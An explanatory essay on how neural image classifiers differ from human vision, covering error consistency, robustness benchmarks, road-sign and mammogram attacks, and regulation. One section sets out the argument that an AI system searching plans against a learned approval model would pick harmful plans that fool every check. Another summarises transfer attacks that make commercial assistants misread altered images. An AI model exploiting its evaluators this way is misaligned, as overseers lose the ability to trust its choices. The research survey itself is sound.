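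People's concepts can also be bad. OpenAI found a "Middle East" neuron in CLIP that was associated with terrorism, and another neuron that responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. CLIP learned from images and captions that people had posted online, but such associations are unacceptable even if some people share them.

The standard can also pass a wrong concept that agrees with the right one on every test image. If all the dogs in a collection have furry ears, a feature for fur near the top of a head will look like an ear feature. Telling the two apart requires images on which the labels disagree, such as a hairless dog, a fur hat or a plastic model of an ear, rather than more photographs of the same kind. A researcher could check a single label this way, using the idea behind cue-conflict images and controversial stimuli.

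How much human likeness should count therefore depends on what the explanation is for. It matters most when people must predict how a network will behave on images unlike any it has processed, because they have no record of its accuracy on such images.

### From "cat" to what people want

Some AI researchers see these findings as a warning about systems that act on a learned idea of what people want. Such a system might plan by searching possible actions for the one that scores highest on a network trained to recognise good outcomes. The network might be right about nearly every outcome that people have ever judged, but a search for the highest score looks for extreme outcomes rather than ordinary ones. The program that Salvatore and colleagues used searched in the same way for whatever scored highest as a cat, and it ended up with static.

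Suppose that one plan in a billion is harmful but gets a higher score from the network than every good plan. A system that searches a thousand plans has a one-in-a-million chance of finding one of these. A system that searches a trillion will find about a thousand, and because it picks the plan with the highest score, it will pick a harmful one. The network is equally accurate in both cases, but the second system fails because it searches more plans.

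In a 2024 LessWrong essay on adversarial examples, Davis asks how seriously to take this argument. He describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues that shows how hard such errors can be to find. They trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After training on a million examples, the network made no mistakes on 10 million test points. Yet the boundary it had learned was a stretched ball that cut through the spheres along most of its axes, so it would misclassify some points on both spheres. Random testing had almost no chance of finding these points, but a search could find them.

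Davis quotes a 2018 exchange between two writers on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected that networks trained by gradient descent would always have "weird squiggles" in what they learn. He thought a powerful intelligence could find these squiggles and that more computing power alone would not remove them. Christiano thought it more likely that classifying every slightly altered image correctly just takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them, and that adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data.

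Davis leans cautiously towards Christiano's view, mainly because Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained networks also changed what people saw. The results of Reznik and colleagues are less encouraging, because their robust networks still often disagreed with people on images far from any photograph, and a strong search would produce such images.

Another reason for optimism is that learned concepts seem to be complete, unlike hand-written rules. An early worry was that programmers would leave something essential out of a description of human values. Katja Grace has pointed out that image generators produce convincing faces without anyone having to specify nostrils. Davis accepts that this makes accidental omissions less likely, but replies that a concept can include everything people would think to mention and still be wrong on inputs unlike its training data. One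 commenter on the essay adds that generating a typical face would not reveal such errors, because nothing pushes the result towards an extreme.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the researcher John Wentworth has developed, holds that the structure of the world leads different learners to certain concepts. Most of what happens inside a tree's cells makes no difference a few metres away, and the properties that do, such as its size and position, fit into a short summary. Any system that learns to predict the world efficiently, whether a person or a network, should arrive at much the same summaries. If human values are built from such concepts, an AI system may learn them without much special effort.

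Vision research offers some evidence that different systems learn the same concepts. The dimensions Hebart found in many different networks were also the ones that best matched people and monkeys, and CLIP's Spider-Man neuron looks like something the brain also learned. But two systems can agree about the typical members of a category and disagree about unusual ones. CLIP's finance neuron responds to piggy banks, as a person would expect, but it also causes CLIP to classify a dog with dollar signs on it as a piggy bank. Even if "what people want" is a natural concept, so is "what people will approve of when asked". The two agree in most of the examples people could provide, but a strong search would find cases where they differ.

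Wei Dai, in a comment on the essay, doubts that adversarial training could close the gap. The method needs a rule for which changes the attacker may make and a correct label for each altered input. With photographs, researchers assume that a tiny change leaves the label the same. No such rule exists for plans that could change the world in any way. Asking people to judge every strange plan would be slow and might give wrong answers, since their judgements may also have adversarial examples.

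Another commenter thinks image classifiers are a misleading comparison because they are "raw perception" and cannot reflect and correct a mistake. The results for LLaVA partly support this. A larger language model could often name the object correctly from the same CLIP activity that led CLIP to name the word. An AI system might likewise check a plan in several ways before acting on it. But whoever wrote "taxi" on the sticky note wasn't also trying to fool a language model. A search that rewards plans for passing every check will favour any plan that fools all of them, so the checks help only to the extent that they fail on different plans.

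## What the differences mean for relying on machine vision

If a network labels 95% of its test photographs correctly, a buyer cannot infer from that score alone that it will do about as well in fog or with a new camera, that it will hold up when someone tries to fool it, or that people will be able to foresee its mistakes. Test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs, nobody has tampered with them, and the score shows how many mistakes the network made but not which images caused them.

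If a network relies on backgrounds, hospital markings or texture, that undermines the first inference, because these can change while the object stays the same. Fragile patterns and interference between features undermine the second. The third fails whenever a network makes mistakes on different images from the ones people find hard, whatever the reason.

A network can also pass one of these tests and fail another. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public ranking of networks by their resistance to attack, includes an example. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog, an ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of distortion, but any of those three networks would have been a bad choice for use in fog.

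### Measuring whether two observers make the same mistakes

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency as a way to compare the mistakes of people and networks. If two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂, and their errors have nothing to do with each other, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of the images equal to

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

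Error consistency is how far the observed agreement exceeds this level, divided by the most it could exceed it.

For two observers who are each 90% accurate, the expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%. If they agree on 88% of the images, the score is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. Out of 100 images, both are wrong on four, compared with one if their errors were unrelated, and each is wrong alone on another six.

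The measure doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a network mistakes it for a truck, that counts as agreement. Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat a high score as necessary for two observers to be using the same strategy, but not as proof that they are.

A difference in accuracy also limits the score. If a network is 99% accurate and a person 90%, they can agree on at most 91% of the images. Expected agreement is 89.2%, so the score can't exceed (0.91 − 0.892) / (1 − 0.892) = 0.17, even if the person also misses every image that the network misses. Qian and colleagues think such differences explain part of the low agreement reported in 2020, when convolutional networks scored close to zero with people on line drawings and cue-conflict images.

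### The latest scores

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on 17 sets of distorted or unusual images, which people saw for 200 milliseconds.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B (very large transformer) | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.28 | 78% |
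| Imagen (image generator used as a classifier) | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, images blurred | 0.37 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, with a filter optimised for agreement | 0.38 | 73% |

Imagen may have come closest to people because it shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Researchers had suggested that the reason was its training to generate images instead of only sorting them. But when Wolff and colleagues gave OpenCLIP blurred images, without retraining it, OpenCLIP agreed with people more than Imagen did. The best amount of blur roughly matched the detail that human vision loses in a 200-millisecond glance. This supports the critics who say that networks and people receive different images, though blurring did not make OpenCLIP agree with people completely. The agreement score of 0.38 is also slightly inflated, because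 the researchers optimised the filter on the same images they used to test it.

Blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to exactly the human level, which makes a high score easier to reach. Wolff and colleagues calculate that the highest possible score on this benchmark is 0.674, for a network that is 67% accurate, and that the maximum falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. A low score therefore doesn't count against a network that rarely makes mistakes.

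Other tests give different figures. *LAION-C* (2025), a newer collection of distorted images, found scores between 0.15 and 0.45. On the 80 black silhouettes in *More Accurate, Less Human*, pairs of people averaged 0.489 but ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, so "human-like" can mean very different scores. The four best commercial models scored between 0.54 and 0.59. But 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than people, and 30 of those scored below the human average. So a buyer can't assume that an accurate model, or a recent commercial one, will make human-like mistakes.

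### Good partners can be hard to supervise

Unlike errors can be useful. Suppose that a person and a network, each 90% accurate, judge every image independently, and a specialist settles the cases where one is right and the other wrong. The only mistakes left are those that both make. If κ is their error consistency and p their shared accuracy, that share is

(1 − p)² + κ × p(1 − p).

The combined error rate is 10% if the errors are identical (κ = 1), no better than either alone. It falls to 4% at κ = 0.33 and to 1% if the errors are unrelated. These figures assume that the specialist is always right and that two wrong answers are always the same. Differing wrong answers would alert the specialist to more mistakes.

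A second network may be less useful as a check than a person would be. Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional networks agreed with one another about which images were hard more than people did. Asking the same model twice helps even less. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) asked vision-language models to list the objects in an image and found that they tended to repeat the same errors across attempts. When a model reviewed its own list, it confirmed true and false entries at nearly the same rate. A second model was better at flagging errors because it shared only part of the first model's tendency to err.

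A network whose errors differ from a person's makes a good partner, but its mistakes are harder for a supervisor to find, because a supervisor can't judge every image and has to choose which answers to check. Suppose the network gets ten images in a hundred wrong, and the supervisor checks only the ten that look hardest, which are the ones a person would get wrong at a glance. If the network's errors are unrelated to a person's, these checks catch one of its ten mistakes on average. They catch four if the error consistency is 0.33, and all ten if it is 1.

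The benefit to the team also depends on people making up their own minds, because a person who adopts the machine's errors no longer provides an independent check. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated less than 20% correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

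### Robust accuracy in late 2026

RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and corrects the result if anyone finds a stronger attack. The table shows its leading entries.

| Test images | Perturbation budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
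| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The ordinary ImageNet network on the list scores 0% under attack. The three leading entries date from 2023 or 2024, and the ranking doesn't include every result. Wu, Huang and colleagues reached 71.54% on ImageNet under AutoAttack by using larger networks and adding artificial images to the training set (*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, 2025).

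Two higher figures quoted earlier need correcting. The CIFAR-10 network listed at 75.28% in Bunzel's survey falls to 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design, so RobustBench ranks it second. The 62.3% for Swin-L on ImageNet in the table by Reznik and colleagues comes from a sample of 1,000 images, and RobustBench lists it at 59.56%. Some corrections are larger. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when someone tried attacks made on another network, and another from 18.50% to 7.40%.

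Whether this resistance is worth having depends on how often someone attacks. The 30 ImageNet networks in the survey by Bunzel lost an average of 8.5 percentage points on unaltered images, but their robust accuracy averaged 46.7%. If attackers alter a share q of the images, and an ordinary network gets all of those wrong, the robust network makes fewer mistakes overall when

46.7 × q > 8.5 × (1 − q),

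or when q is above about 15%. Few users face that many attacks. But if a mistake under attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the threshold drops to about 2%. A bank that checks identity documents and an app that sorts holiday photographs should therefore make different choices.

These benchmarks cover only small changes to photographs from familiar collections. They don't test stickers, changes of pose or images unlike any photograph. In these cases, robust networks still often give different labels from people.

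### Vision-language models and altered images

Many people now use machine vision by asking an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about an image. Outsiders can't compute the gradients of the models behind these assistants, but they can alter an image to mislead several public models and then try it on a private one. This works because different networks share some weaknesses.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested five commercial models from October 2026 or shortly before, namely three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. For each model, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of images, altering one image in each pair to make the model respond as if it showed the content of the other. The attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, compared with about 45% for the best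 earlier method on the same models. Against GPT-5.6-Luna, the success rate rose from 25.0% to 55.7%. Luna itself had not changed, so its apparent resistance to the earlier method was partly due to the weakness of that attack.

Newer models aren't reliably harder to fool. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against Claude 4.7. These rates can't be subtracted from 100% to get the equivalent of robust accuracy on ImageNet, because the models answer in free text, researchers must decide how close an answer must come to the target, and such studies commonly allow pixel changes of up to 16/255. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) adds that such rates describe the models and settings tested and don't establish that every application is equally vulnerable.

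Adversarial changes to an image can cause errors that seem strange to people. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) altered a picture of a woman so that public CLIP models represented it internally like a picture of a man. Shown the original and the altered copy side by side, Claude Opus 4.6 answered that they were two different people, citing their apparent genders. Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking also answered that they were not the same person. The alterations still work in a screenshot, which matters because people often share images that way.

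Some of these changes are also meaningful to people, like those in earlier attacks designed to fool several networks at once. One altered image in the same paper contains a figure resembling Elon Musk with a cigarette and legible pieces of the words "Elon", "is" and "smoke". A person who looked closely might therefore notice the tampering, but someone who relies on an assistant to describe an image has little reason to look closely.

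Defences for these models are at an early stage. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) leaves the model unchanged but rephrases the user's question, splits it into simpler ones and combines the answers. This improved resistance to several kinds of attack and kept accuracy on ordinary images competitive. It should work best when an attack depends on the exact question, and less well when the image misleads the model regardless of the question.

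### Road vehicles

In the best-known laboratory demonstration, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, as described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Their network classified it as a speed-limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car. People still see a stop sign with stickers on it. But the researchers had trained the network themselves and gave it cropped pictures of the sign, and its output did not control a car.

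In 2020 researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a short piece of tape on a 35 mph sign, and the camera in a 2016 Tesla read it as 85 mph. The car, which was on cruise control, then began to speed up. A newer version of the camera system did not make this mistake.

A broader field test suggests that such results don't generalise well. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on commercial cars. Some worked every time on a particular function of a particular car, but overall they succeeded much less often than the academic results had suggested. One likely reason is that many cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attack meant to hide the sign has to prevent detection during the whole approach. Storing detections makes these attacks harder without improving the network's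 concept of a stop sign.

Real crashes have involved ordinary conditions that a system handled badly, rather than hidden adversarial patterns. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The human operator, who was supposed to catch such errors, had been looking at a phone. The crash shows that failures of design and supervision can combine, but it provides little evidence about texture bias or adversarial examples.

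Human-like perception isn't necessary for safe driving, either. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles driven by the company's driverless cars with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. They use laser and radar as well as cameras, so the study doesn't show how their image networks would do alone, or how the cars would do outside the cities where they operate.

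### Medical imaging

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested a diagnostic network and five radiologists on altered mammograms in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety under attacks of adversarial images*. They used a second network to add or remove signs of cancer. The altered images fooled the diagnostic network 69.1% of the time, and the radiologists each identified between 29% and 71% of them as fakes. The radiologists may have missed so many because the changes were more meaningful than adversarial static. Human review is therefore a weak defence against altered images that also look plausible to people.

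In field tests, most problems have come from the conditions in which systems are used. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease in clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, it rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too low in quality to grade, often because nurses had taken them in poorly lit rooms. The system's accuracy on good images had not predicted this problem. Rejecting the images was safer than guessing, but patients then had to make another trip to see a specialist, and nurses were frustrated when a rejected image looked healthy to them.

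The best evidence for a human-machine team comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. In one group, an AI system marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in this group and 5.0 under standard double reading, with similar false-positive rates. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. The trial didn't measure error consistency, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the system detecting cancers that radiologists tend to miss.

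The cues people use to recognise objects are a doubtful standard for machine vision, since medical and satellite networks often rely on colour or texture for good reason. A hospital learns more from testing a network on its own patients and scanners than from testing whether the network sees a cat as people do.

### Why documented attacks are rare

Publicly documented cases of criminals using subtle adversarial images against cars or medical systems are very rare, possibly because simpler methods work. Someone can cause a crash by removing a stop sign, or commit insurance fraud by submitting another patient's scan. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) found in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* that phishing websites got past a commercial image-based detector with simple changes such as blurring or cropping a company's logo.

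Another possibility is that attacks happen and nobody recognises them. A successful attack looks like an ordinary mistake, and companies seldom keep every image or publish their failures. This can't be ruled out, but for cars the first explanation is more convincing. A physical attack has to work at many distances and angles, could get the attacker caught, and brings most criminals no money.

An online attacker can try many images from anywhere with little effort, and benefits directly if a prohibited picture gets past a moderation system or an assistant endorses a false claim. *One Attack to Fool Them All* reports failures of image moderation. The lack of reported attacks on cars is therefore weak evidence that attacks on online services will stay rare.

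### What the law and official guidance ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Developers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The article also requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples "where appropriate", but it doesn't specify how large a perturbation a system must withstand or how accurate it must remain under attack. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much.

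As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these requirements directly to many medical devices but leaves cars mainly to separate vehicle rules. Article 15 therefore doesn't apply to a car's image classifier in the same way as it does to a program that reads mammograms.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the latest edition of its *Adversarial Machine Learning* taxonomy in March 2025. This voluntary guidance classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, and by the stage of a system's life. It calls adversarial examples evasion attacks and discusses three main defences: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input, while formal verification proves that no change within a given size limit can alter the answer. NIST warns that all three have drawbacks,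 including lower accuracy or more computation.

Neither document calls for a comparison with human perception, though some official tests come close. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, includes a model of a competent driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. It uses this model to determine which collisions a car should avoid, so it compares how the driver and the car react, not what they can recognise. In medicine, US regulators often expect studies that measure whether doctors read the same scans more accurately with a program's help than without it. If such a study also recorded the program's own answers, the program's makers could calculate error consistency from the results with almost no extra work.
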